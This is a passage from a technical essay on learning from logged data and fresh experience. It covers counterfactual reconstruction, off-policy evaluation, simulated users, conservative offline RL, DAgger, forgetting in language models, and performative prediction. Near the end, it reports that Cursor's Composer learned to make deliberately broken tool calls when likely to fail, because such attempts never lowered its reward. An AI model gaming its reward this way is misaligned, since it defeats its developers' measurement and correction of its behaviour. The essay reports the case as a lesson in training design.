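*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, by Buesing and colleagues at DeepMind, tests this on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10-by-10 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. At each step, each tile appears empty with probability 0.9, whatever it contains. The player therefore has to combine many glimpses to work out the layout, which is the hidden circumstance.

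Buesing and colleagues predicted the scores of three policies, from almost perfect to almost random, using a log of 50-step games played at random. A network that generated layouts from scratch often produced unsolvable ones, so its predictions were far off. When another network inferred each layout from a full recorded game, the predictions were accurate. The error fell as the network received more steps of each recording. Importance weighting had relative errors above 0.8 for all three policies, because random play rarely resembles skilled play. Policies trained on the inferred layouts also did better than those trained on generated ones.

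These results depend on information that an engineer replaying a day of email doesn't have. The researchers supplied the true rules of the game, which leave nothing to chance once the layout is known, and trained their networks with access to the true layouts. Buesing and colleagues also warn that poor inference can make alternatives look too good. If a client refused a meeting because she was travelling, but the network attributes the refusal to the assistant's wording, the reconstruction will wrongly show that better wording would have succeeded.

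### Two models that no data can tell apart

Even perfect knowledge of W may not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion. Suppose a person agrees to half of all requests, whether the assistant asks bluntly or politely. The answer might depend only on the person's mood, so that on any occasion both requests would get the same answer. Or the person might agree only to blunt requests on half of all occasions and only to polite ones on the other half, so that the two requests would always get opposite answers.

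| Hidden circumstance (each on half of all occasions) | Same-answer model | Opposite-answer model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blunt: yes. Polite: yes | Blunt: yes. Polite: no |
| B | Blunt: no. Polite: no | Blunt: no. Polite: yes |

Both models give a 50% success rate for each kind of request. Suppose the log shows a blunt request and the answer "no". In both models, the circumstance must have been B. A polite request in B would have failed under the same-answer model and succeeded under the opposite-answer model.

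More data can't settle this, because each occasion shows the answer to only one kind of request. In a randomised experiment with a million people, about half of each group would say yes under either model. Asking the same person again politely doesn't help, because that person has already heard the blunt request. The ambiguity matters when someone wants to know whether a particular failure was avoidable, but it doesn't affect averages, since always asking politely succeeds half the time in both models.

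If the two success rates differ, data can at least narrow the range. Suppose blunt requests succeed on 50 of 100 occasions and polite ones would succeed on 80. Bluntness would have worked on at most 50 of those 80 occasions, so politeness would have worked on at least 30 of the 50 occasions when bluntness failed. After a recorded "no" to a blunt request, the probability that politeness would have worked is therefore between 60% and 100%.

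Getting a single number requires a further assumption. One option is monotonicity, which means that an action that raises the success rate never turns a success into a failure. Politeness then works on all 50 occasions when bluntness works and on exactly 30 (60%) of the other 50. When the two success rates are equal, monotonicity implies the same-answer model. Monotonicity is often plausible, but it cannot be tested with data.

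*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) extended the idea to more than two outcomes. Its condition, counterfactual stability, allows the outcome to change from i to j only if the new action multiplies j's probability by more than i's. In the paper's example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the recorded action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the new action. The recorded outcome is 2. One causal model that fits these probabilities implies that the new action would have led to outcome 3, and another implies outcome 4. Stability rules out outcome 3, because the new action makes it less likely while leaving the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

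A rule called Gumbel-Max satisfies the condition. Each outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. Each outcome then occurs with the correct probability. To reconstruct an occasion, one draws random numbers that would have produced the recorded outcome, then recalculates the scores with the same numbers and the alternative action's probabilities. In the example, the outcome remains 2 about 77% of the time and otherwise changes to 4. That figure depends on the choice of Gumbel-Max, since other causal models fit the same data and can give different figures.

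### Reconstructed patients

Oberst and Sontag applied the method to a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They recorded 1,000 simulated patients treated by a policy with access to all the information about them, which took a random action 5% of the time. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, fitted a model of the world to the remaining data, and derived a new treatment policy from that model.

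The new policy was worse than the recorded one by design, but importance weighting, ordinary simulation with the fitted model, and the counterfactual reconstructions all indicated that it was better. The reconstructions' mistake is unsurprising, because they used the same fitted model and therefore contained its errors.

The reconstructions were more useful for finding the error. In about 10% of cases, the patient died in the log but, according to the model, would most likely have survived under the new policy. A doctor could look up these patients' full records. In one case, the new policy would have stopped treatment several times while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The fitted model had no glucose readings, and in its data, patients whose other vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped. A reconstruction can point an expert to a suspicious case even when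 the average it supports is wrong.

### Causes that the log omits

The recorded sepsis policy had access to glucose levels, so it probably stopped treatment mainly when stopping was safe. If so, the unrecorded glucose level affected both the decision to stop and its result, and the log makes stopping look better than it is. Unlike the problem with the blunt and polite requests, this distorts averages as well as single cases. Recording more of the same data wouldn't remove the distortion, but an experiment with randomly chosen actions would.

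*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a short corridor beside a pool of lava. When the wind is unfavourable, anyone who steps forward is blown into the lava. The expert in the recordings can feel the wind and waits until it is safe, so every recorded step forward ends well. A learner that can't feel the wind concludes that stepping forward is safe. The expert also occasionally takes a longer route without lava.

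To separate what the log reveals from what it leaves open, they write the result of an action as an average over what the expert would have done:

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = ∑ P(a′ | s) · P(s′ would follow a | s, expert chose a′)

Here s is the situation, s′ the next one, and the sum runs over the expert's possible actions a′. The log gives the second factor only when a′ is the same as a. Suppose the expert steps forward 70% of the time and waits the other 30%. The log shows that stepping forward was safe every time the expert did it. When the expert waited, stepping forward could have been safe every time, or never. A learner that always steps forward is therefore safe between 70% and 100% of the time.

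Huang and colleagues train a world model that predicts the recorded results for actions the expert took and something close to the worst case for other actions. Its predictions for those other actions tend toward places where less skilled players ended up, such as the lava. They then train a policy on rollouts from this model and compare it with a standard method that uses the recorded results as they are.

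| Task | Success with the standard method | Success with pessimistic rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor with wind | 51.3% | 91.9% |
| Maze with swamps | 34.7% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot with falling rocks | 62.9% | 81.5% |

In the swamp maze, the shortcut crosses three cells, each of which traps the player with probability 0.3. A player who crosses without knowing the cells' state succeeds with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. The standard method reached the goal almost exactly that often, while the pessimistic policy took the detour.

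Pessimism works well here because the hidden danger is real and the recordings include a safe alternative. If the wind had been harmless, the corridor policy would still have taken about 39 steps instead of 13. The robot result is also weaker evidence for reconstructing inputs from logs alone, because the world model received extra data in which the researchers overrode the expert's decision to wait and recorded the collisions. The theory assumes that the hidden cause changes independently at every step, but a client's calendar stays much the same all day.

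### Removing an algorithm's influence from network records

*CausalSim*, which warns about replaying traces unchanged, also describes a way to correct them. Its main case is video streaming, in which an algorithm chooses the picture quality of each short chunk of video. Engineers often test a new algorithm by replaying the download speeds that viewers had with an old one. But those speeds depend on the old algorithm as well as the connection. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that requests small, low-quality chunks tends to get lower speeds on the same connection.

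The method treats the condition of the line as the hidden circumstance and assumes that the viewer's algorithm doesn't affect it. It also needs data from a randomised trial, which assigns each viewer an algorithm at random. Every algorithm is then used on the same mix of lines, so differences between the groups' recorded speeds come from the algorithms.

In the simplest version, download speed is a number for the chunk's size multiplied by a number for the line. Suppose viewers assigned to small chunks average 2 megabits per second and those assigned to large chunks average 3. The two groups' lines are equally good on average, so large chunks must download 1.5 times as fast as small ones on the same line. A small chunk that downloaded at 4 megabits per second would have downloaded at 6 if it had been large. This multiplication assumption plays the same role as monotonicity did for the polite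 request. It rules out the possibility that the lines that are best for small chunks are worst for large ones.

The practical version uses neural networks instead of a single multiplication. The first network estimates the condition of the line from the recorded speed and the chunk chosen. A second network predicts from this estimate which algorithm the viewer had. The first is trained to make that prediction fail, which removes traces of the algorithm from the estimate. The estimate must still allow a third network to predict what happens next.

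The developers tested this on more than ten months of data from Puffer, a research streaming service, covering over 230,000 viewing sessions and five algorithms. They left out one algorithm's data and predicted its results from the others. CausalSim's predictions of how often playback stalled were off by at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for a simulator that replayed the recorded speeds and 29% to 187% for a neural network trained without the correction. For one algorithm, both of these other simulators predicted behaviour closer to that of the algorithm that produced the log than to that of the algorithm being tested.

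A live trial gives stronger evidence, because it involved settings nobody had used before. The developers used CausalSim to adjust an algorithm called BOLA1, then released the new version on Puffer. The new version stalled 0.7 times as often as another algorithm, BBA, at similar picture quality. The simulator that replayed recorded speeds had predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as often, which would have led an engineer to reject the improvement.

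These tests check averages and distributions. They can't check the reconstruction of a single session, because the viewer had only one algorithm at the time. The method also fails if actions change the hidden circumstance. For example, it doesn't work for a program that chooses the route through the network, because a different route has a different capacity. To use the method for the email assistant, a company would have to assign several versions to users at random and treat as fixed only the circumstances that the assistant can't influence. These might include a client's timetable over a single morning, but they wouldn't include a user's patience.

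### Redrawing what a camera would have seen

Camera images are in one respect easier to reconstruct than people's replies. The objects around a car have definite shapes and positions at any given moment, so a camera two metres to the left would have recorded one particular image, and measurements from other instruments can help to reconstruct it. There is no such independent record of how a person would have replied to a question that nobody asked.

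Even so, errors in reconstructed images can change the result of a test. Driving simulators that redraw the scene from a new position build each vehicle from the recorded images, which usually show only some of its sides. When the cars leave their recorded paths, the missing sides come into view as holes or smears. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead generates a complete three-dimensional vehicle from one recorded image. It keeps the reconstructed background and fits the vehicle to the size and position given by the log and laser measurements.

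They then tested one planner with different versions of the same vehicle. Each of the 54 runs lasted 16 seconds and used one of nine recorded scenes, with all other traffic removed. The vehicle cut in front of the planner's car, approached it or stood still. Every version used the same controller, starting position and vehicle outlines for detecting collisions, so only the images given to the planner differed.

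| Appearance of the other vehicle | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|
| Built from the recorded images (Street Gaussians) | 12 of 54 (22.2%) |
| Completed by an existing general-purpose generator (TRELLIS) | 33 of 54 (61.1%) |
| Completed by RECAST | 34 of 54 (63.0%) |

The gap between the first and last rows is 40.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 25.9 to 55.6. An engineer who saw only the first row might blame the planner for crashes caused by damaged pictures. A misread picture changes the car's path, and the new path exposes more of the missing sides.

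Most of the improvement comes from showing a complete vehicle, since RECAST outperformed the generator it adapts by only one run. The results don't show which collision rate is correct, because nobody drove these encounters with real cameras. Zhao and colleagues report that, on several measures, their scenes resemble real camera images more closely than the Street Gaussians scenes do. But a plausible vehicle can still have the wrong rear lights, and a planner might respond to them.

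### Simulating the person who replies

Developers often simulate users by asking an ordinary chat model to play one. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that such models make unrealistic users because their training has made them cooperative and thorough. The team instead trained a small model, UserLM-8b, to write the human side of conversations. They used 343,951 conversations from WildChat, the collection that Williams and colleagues used for their public test. The model received a short description of what the user wanted in each conversation and learned to write the user's messages and decide when to stop.

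UserLM-8b behaved more like a person than GPT-4o did on several measures. A program that detects machine-written text rated UserLM-8b's opening messages as 80% likely to be human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. In another test, the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the simulated user's question and asked the user for it. GPT-4o dropped the user role and tried to answer in about 61% of cases, compared with about 6% for UserLM-8b.

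They then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, attempt 65 maths and programming tasks in conversation with each simulated user. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The assistant was the same, so the choice of simulated user accounts for the difference of about 17 points.

The lower score may not be the more accurate one. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a name for a function. Real users also omit details and add requirements, but no people attempted these tasks for comparison. A simulated user whose writing generally resembles a person's may also still respond to a particular answer differently than a person would.

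Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, tested newer models with a simulated user who reports software faults. They studied 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant and classified whether developers described a fault clearly or vaguely, and whether they offered a correct idea of its cause, a tentative wrong guess, a firm but wrong claim, or nothing. Their simulated user changes between these styles during a conversation, as the real developers did. Each task has a fixed set of facts that the user may mention, but which fact comes next depends on the agent's work and on test results.

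They compared this user with an ideal user who always described the fault clearly and its cause correctly. Each agent had up to five turns on each of 50 tasks. Solving a task in the first turn earned 1 point, solving it in the third earned 0.6, and failing earned nothing.

| Agent's model | Score with the ideal user | Score with the changing user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 |
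| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Three agents did worse with the changing user and one did better, so subtracting a constant from the ideal-user scores would not correct them. The ranking stayed the same, although Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-6-Astra grew from 0.032 to 0.088. With 50 tasks, some of these shifts could be due to chance. The ideal user is unusual, since only 19% of recorded sessions that changed code opened with a clear description and a correct cause, and fewer than 1% continued that way for five turns.

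Wu and colleagues draw the whole sequence of styles before the conversation starts, so that every agent deals with the same user. This makes the comparison fairer, but the style of the user's messages doesn't respond to the agent, although their content does. A real developer might become vague after a confusing answer or precise after a good question.

Both simulated users also learned from conversations with other assistants. The developers in the recorded sessions changed their style partly in response to the commercial assistant's replies, and the WildChat users were answering GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a changed model writes in ways those assistants rarely did, the data contain few human reactions to such writing, and the simulated user has to extrapolate.

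## Keeping offline learning close to fresh experience

Weights, filters and simulated users are meant to supply experience that the log lacks. Developers can also train the model so that it needs less of it. They have to choose how much the model may change in one offline phase, how much fresh data to mix with the old, and how soon the changed model acts again.

### How far the model may move

One way to limit movement is a penalty for departing from the logged behaviour. The offline phase then looks for the policy π′ that maximises

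average reward − β · KL(π′‖π)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier model's policy π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

π′(a | h) ∝ π(a | h) · exp(r(h, a)/β)

so training multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows with the reward. An action that the earlier model never took keeps a probability of zero, however highly the changed model values it.

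In the email example, the earlier model asked about 5% of vague requests and guessed on the rest. Asking is worth 6 and guessing is worth 5. The last column of the table shows roughly how many fresh requests 200 logged ones are worth.

| Penalty β | Share of requests on which the changed model asks | Average reward | Effective size of 200 logged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5% | 5.05 | 200 |
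| 1 | 13% | 5.13 | 179 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 5.28 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 5.89 | 13 |
| 0 | 100% | 6.00 | 10 |

Strengthening the penalty makes the log better evidence about the changed model but reduces the model's improvement over the old one, eventually to almost nothing. If the penalty is weak enough for the model to get nearly all the available reward, the log contains little evidence that it does.

The table also relies on accurate estimates of each action's value. Suppose the earlier model passed one request in 1,000 to a colleague, and the changed model estimates the value of doing so at 7, when the true value is 1. With β = 1, the changed model passes on 0.7% of requests, which does little harm. With β = 0.2, it passes on 72% of them, and its true average reward falls to about 2.3.

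### Cautious values for rarely tried actions

Developers can instead lower the value estimates for actions with few examples in the log. A simple rule subtracts c/√n from the estimate for an action that appears n times. Suppose 1,000 logged requests contain 949 guesses, 50 questions and the one request that went to a colleague. With c = 3, the estimates become 4.90 for guessing, 5.58 for asking and 4 for passing on, so the model correctly chooses to ask. With c = 1, passing on still has the highest estimate. With c = 10, the model goes back to guessing, because 50 examples of asking are too few to keep its estimate above the one for guessing.

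Counting doesn't work for a model that reads long histories, because almost no situation occurs twice. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead adds a term to the training loss. The term lowers the values of actions that the learner is currently likely to choose and raises the values of actions in the log. Values therefore fall most for actions that the learner is likely to choose but that rarely appear in the log.

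Neither method provides any new evidence, so if passing requests on really were worth 7, a cautious model would never find out.

### Rehearsing an old skill

Developers also replay logs to preserve old skills, and the later inputs in those logs don't have to match what the changed model would do. David Rolnick and colleagues showed this in 2019 with CLEAR, a method for agents that learn several games or tasks in turn. In its standard form, half of each training batch comes from the agent's current play and half from a store of its past play. The agent learns about rewards from both halves, using the V-trace correction on the older half.

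CLEAR adds two penalties on the replayed half, one on the divergence KL(π‖π′) between the action probabilities stored in the log and the current ones, and one on the squared difference between the stored and current value estimates. The agent learns the new task from the fresh half, while the penalties keep its behaviour in old situations close to what it was. Rolnick and colleagues found that this greatly reduced forgetting, even though the agent had no information about when the task changed.

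This kind of rehearsal treats a recorded history as a question with a known answer. If the email assistant once replied well to a message in French, developers can train it to keep giving that reply, whatever the sender wrote next. Replay used to predict consequences relies on the sender's next message, which applies only if the changed model would still have sent the same reply.

Like maximum-likelihood replay, rehearsal also preserves habits that the developers wanted to remove, so they have to decide which entries to use.

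### An expert labels what the learner reaches

Fresh data can cover situations that the log lacks. DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) collects such data interactively. It first trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled situations to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it. After several rounds, the developers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

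Suppose the email assistant has learned to ask about the time, and the user answers, "After lunch, if possible." If the demonstrations contain no such answer, the assistant may handle it badly. Under DAgger, a human secretary would read the exchange and write the next email, proposing two o'clock to the client. The training data for the next round would include the exchange and the secretary's email.

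The labels let researchers measure the learner's error rate in situations it reaches itself, which is the rate the linear bound on compounding errors requires. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most about u·T·ε, plus a constant, where u is again the most that one different action can add to the total cost and ε is the error of the best available policy on the combined data.

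They also tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, collecting one lap per round. A program that learned only from a human's laps kept falling off the track, however many laps it received, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

The expert has to label situations that the learner's mistakes created, which takes time and can be difficult. The learner also has to make those mistakes first, which is harmless in a racing game but not in a real car.

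### When language models learn from their own answers

A language model can easily produce fresh data for tasks such as maths problems, which don't require a response from anything outside the model. Since 2025, several groups have studied whether training on such data also protects the model's other abilities.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating given answers. For maths and chemistry, those answers came from stronger models. Other copies learned by reinforcement learning, writing their own answers and receiving a reward for correct ones. The team tried dozens of training settings so that they could compare copies that had become equally good at the new task.

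The copies trained by reinforcement learning scored almost as well as before on six unrelated tests. The fine-tuned copies lost more of their old ability the better they became at the new task. This trade-off was about the same on the chemistry questions for fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The best predictor of forgetting the team found for either method was the divergence between the original and the trained model on the *new* task's prompts. In a small experiment with images, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

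The image experiment shows why two equally accurate models can differ in this way. A network classified handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even one. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network outputs "4" 60% of the time, "0" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. If training removes only the odd digits, the outputs become 75% "4" and 25% "0", and KL(π′‖π) is 0.22. If an outside teacher labels every even picture "0", the network also becomes perfectly accurate, but the divergence is 1.61. Reinforcement learning tends toward the first solution because it reweights answers that the network already gives.

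Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified setting, although the proof concerns KL(π′‖π) and their best predictor of forgetting was KL(π‖π′). The difference may not matter much, since KL(π′‖π) predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment (93%, compared with 96%).

Reinforcement learning also differs from fine-tuning in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To see which difference mattered, the team compared four methods on the chemistry questions. The model forgot little with the two methods that used its current answers and more with the two that used stored answers from other models, whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers.

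Stored data isn't always harmful, however. In the image experiment, fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the network's own answers preserved even more of its earlier learning than reinforcement learning did.

### Why the model's own old answers are not enough

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models of 1 to 8 billion parameters could safely train on logs of their own correct answers. Before training, each model answered questions on one of three tasks, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Models trained on these answers forgot more than models that made similar gains through reinforcement learning. Models forgot much less when they instead wrote new answers to train on at the start of each pass through the questions.

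This is surprising, because the proof in *RL's Razor* implies that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the closest policy that is always right. But the proof covers the full range of answers the model might write, and training uses only a limited sample. The model may learn the details of the stored answers and drift away from other answers it could have written. The results for different learning rates fit this explanation but don't prove it. Fine-tuning usually needed large updates to match the gains of reinforcement learning, while smaller updates caused less forgetting but also taught the model less. *TMS* (2026) similarly attributes forgetting to training a changing model on fixed supervision.

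Chen and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without the penalty for departing from the original model. In most cases this made little difference, which suggests that the fresh answers limited forgetting more than the penalty did.

Fine-tuning on another model's answers does less damage if the two models are similar. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model both learned from a larger Qwen model, and the Gemma model forgot across a much wider range of tests. On one set of science questions, the fine-tuned Qwen model outperformed models trained by reinforcement learning. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) reports that adapting the training data to the model's style reduces forgetting, but that improved fine-tuning methods can't remove it completely if the data still differs from what the model would write.

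### Evidence that fresh answers do not prevent forgetting

Reinforcement learning can cause serious forgetting too. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made the models lose earlier skills. The researchers suggest that some previous tests were too easy. For example, one study used data sets that were two to seven years older than the model, so the model may have learned much of the material beforehand.

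This doesn't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning forgets *less* than fine-tuning. But it does weaken the idea that a small change on the new task guarantees a small change elsewhere. Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence has to be small on the old tasks' prompts. If rewards range from 0 to B and answers have H tokens, they show that

change in old-task reward ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

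where D is the average divergence per token between the earlier and the changed model, measured along answers that the *earlier* model would write. With B = 1, H = 200 and D = 0.0001, the average reward can fall by at most 0.1. For 1,000-token answers, the limit rises to about 0.22.

The old log contains the histories needed to measure D, and the policy penalty in CLEAR measures nearly the same quantity. The log can therefore still show whether the changed model has kept an old skill, even if it no longer shows what that model would encounter. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning uses the new task's prompts instead. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, that penalty didn't reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn.

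Privacy or cost sometimes prevents developers from keeping old data, so Luo and colleagues propose a method that needs no log. It identifies the weights that changed most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them.

### A model that teaches itself

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only examples of good work. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model in two roles to get fresh training data from such examples. As the student, the model is given only the task and writes an answer. As the teacher, it is also given an expert's example, and it computes probabilities for every possible next token at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. As in DAgger, the teacher labels situations that the learner produced.

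The teacher stays closer to the original model than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning does. In a test of software tools, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a fine-tuned model. The original model solved 42% of the tasks and the teacher solved all of them, as expected, since the example contained a correct solution.

The team also taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. With self-distillation, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly and 98% of questions that used the facts indirectly. With fine-tuning, it scored 80% on both. When a model learned three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier ones, while fine-tuning quickly damaged each skill once training moved on to the next.

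Part of the benefit came from the student's fresh answers. When the researchers instead trained the student on the teacher's stored answers, it did better on the tool tasks than with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than with the full method.

Self-distillation depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better at 7 billion parameters and 7 points better at 14 billion. It also had difficulty teaching step-by-step reasoning to models that didn't already do it. This is the same trade-off as with β, because a method that keeps a model close to its old behaviour is less suitable for changing that behaviour much.

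In these experiments, "on-policy" means only that the current model wrote the answers. If the email assistant practises by writing new replies to Tuesday's messages, the client's next message still comes from the log.

### Several short steps

The changed model has to act again to get the client's real response. If it acts after only a small change, each new log covers most of what the next version will do. Suppose developers train the email assistant offline with β = 0.5, let it work for a day, use that day's log for the next offline phase, and repeat. The share of vague requests on which it asks rises from 5% to 28%, then to 74% and 96%. A sample of 200 requests from each of the three successive logs is about as informative for evaluating the next version as 95, 97 and 162 fresh requests, respectively.

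If the developers run all three phases on the first log, the assistant also ends up asking 96% of the time, but the 200 original requests are then worth only about 11 fresh ones. Penalising each phase separately therefore keeps the model close to its evidence only if the model acts between phases.

Cursor follows this approach with Composer. Jackson and colleagues write that the five-hour cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. They add that even fresh user feedback is noisy, and older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor reports, without margins of error, that in a comparison on live users the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

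Cursor's code-suggestion model, Tab, shows how a fresh log can also lose coverage. Jain describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept with probability p, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests didn't change, the total number of accepted suggestions was almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main gain was fewer unwanted interruptions.

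When Tab shows nothing, the log can't record whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. As the model learns to show nothing in doubtful cases, it collects less data about them. It needs some randomness in its choices to detect changes in users' preferences.

### What fresh experience costs

Short cycles work only if feedback arrives quickly. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before anyone checks the result. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that feedback on running a business or winning a court case may take months or years. In such tasks, developers also can't send a thousand copies of the model back to the same starting point to find out which action made the difference.

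Learning from live use also takes a lot of data. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and all of them train one model toward the same goal. One person's email provides far less data. According to the essay, no company has yet shown a model learning different things for different users from live use.

Training on fresh data takes more computation and time than training on stored data, even when no user is involved. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student model had to generate new answers during training.

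The most serious drawback is that a new version's mistakes affect real users. Cursor's tests before each release can't catch every fault, because some appear only in use. At first, the company discarded training examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail, because those attempts never lowered its reward. Cursor now counts broken calls as failures.

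How much experimenting is acceptable depends on the worst possible result. Suppose the email assistant handles 1,000 vague requests and passes 1% of them to a colleague to learn what happens. Those ten requests each earn a reward of 1 instead of 6, so the total falls by 50 from a possible 6,000. That is a small loss for correcting a badly wrong estimate. But even one trial would be too many if the untested action could delete someone's mailbox.

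### When each release changes the next data

When developers retrain a model on fresh data after every release, each version affects what people do, which changes the data for the next version. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied whether this process converges. They call a model performatively stable if retraining on data collected after its release produces the same model.

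Their condition uses three quantities. The first, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The second, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best value. The third, L, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

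ε < γ / L

and each round reduces the distance to that model to at most εL/γ of what it was.

Suppose an assistant that books meetings has one parameter, the predicted length θ in minutes. People tend to fill the time they have, so meetings in a slot of θ minutes last 20 + 0.5θ minutes on average. The loss is half the squared error, so γ and L are both 1, and ε is 0.5. If the assistant first predicts 30 minutes, meetings average 35, and it predicts 35 after retraining. The next predictions are 37.5 and 38.75, and they approach 40. If meetings instead lasted 20 + 1.2θ minutes on average, ε would be 1.2, and the predictions would rise from 30 to 56, 87 and 125 and keep growing.

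Limiting the size of each change sometimes helps. Suppose an assistant forecasts how many people will visit a canteen, and users stay away if the forecast is high, so that a forecast of θ brings 220 − 1.2θ people. A forecast of 100 would be correct. Starting from 90, full retraining moves the forecast to 112, then to about 86, then to about 117, so the errors grow. If each update moves only halfway toward the new data, the forecast goes from 90 to 101 and then to 99.9. Halfway steps wouldn't help with the meetings that last 20 + 1.2θ minutes, because every update there moves in the wrong direction.

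A stable model also isn't always the best one. Suppose longer slots also make meeting lengths vary more, with a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the slot. Retraining still settles at 40 minutes, where the average squared error is 100. A fixed prediction of 32 minutes would differ from the average meeting length by 4 minutes, but meetings would vary less, and the average squared error would be only 80. Retraining doesn't find this value because it fits the latest data without accounting for how a different prediction would change that data.

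The guarantee doesn't extend directly to large neural networks, whose losses usually lack the required curvature. It also assumes that the data depend only on the model version in use, but earlier versions will still influence an email user who has learned over several months to trust the assistant, even after the next update.
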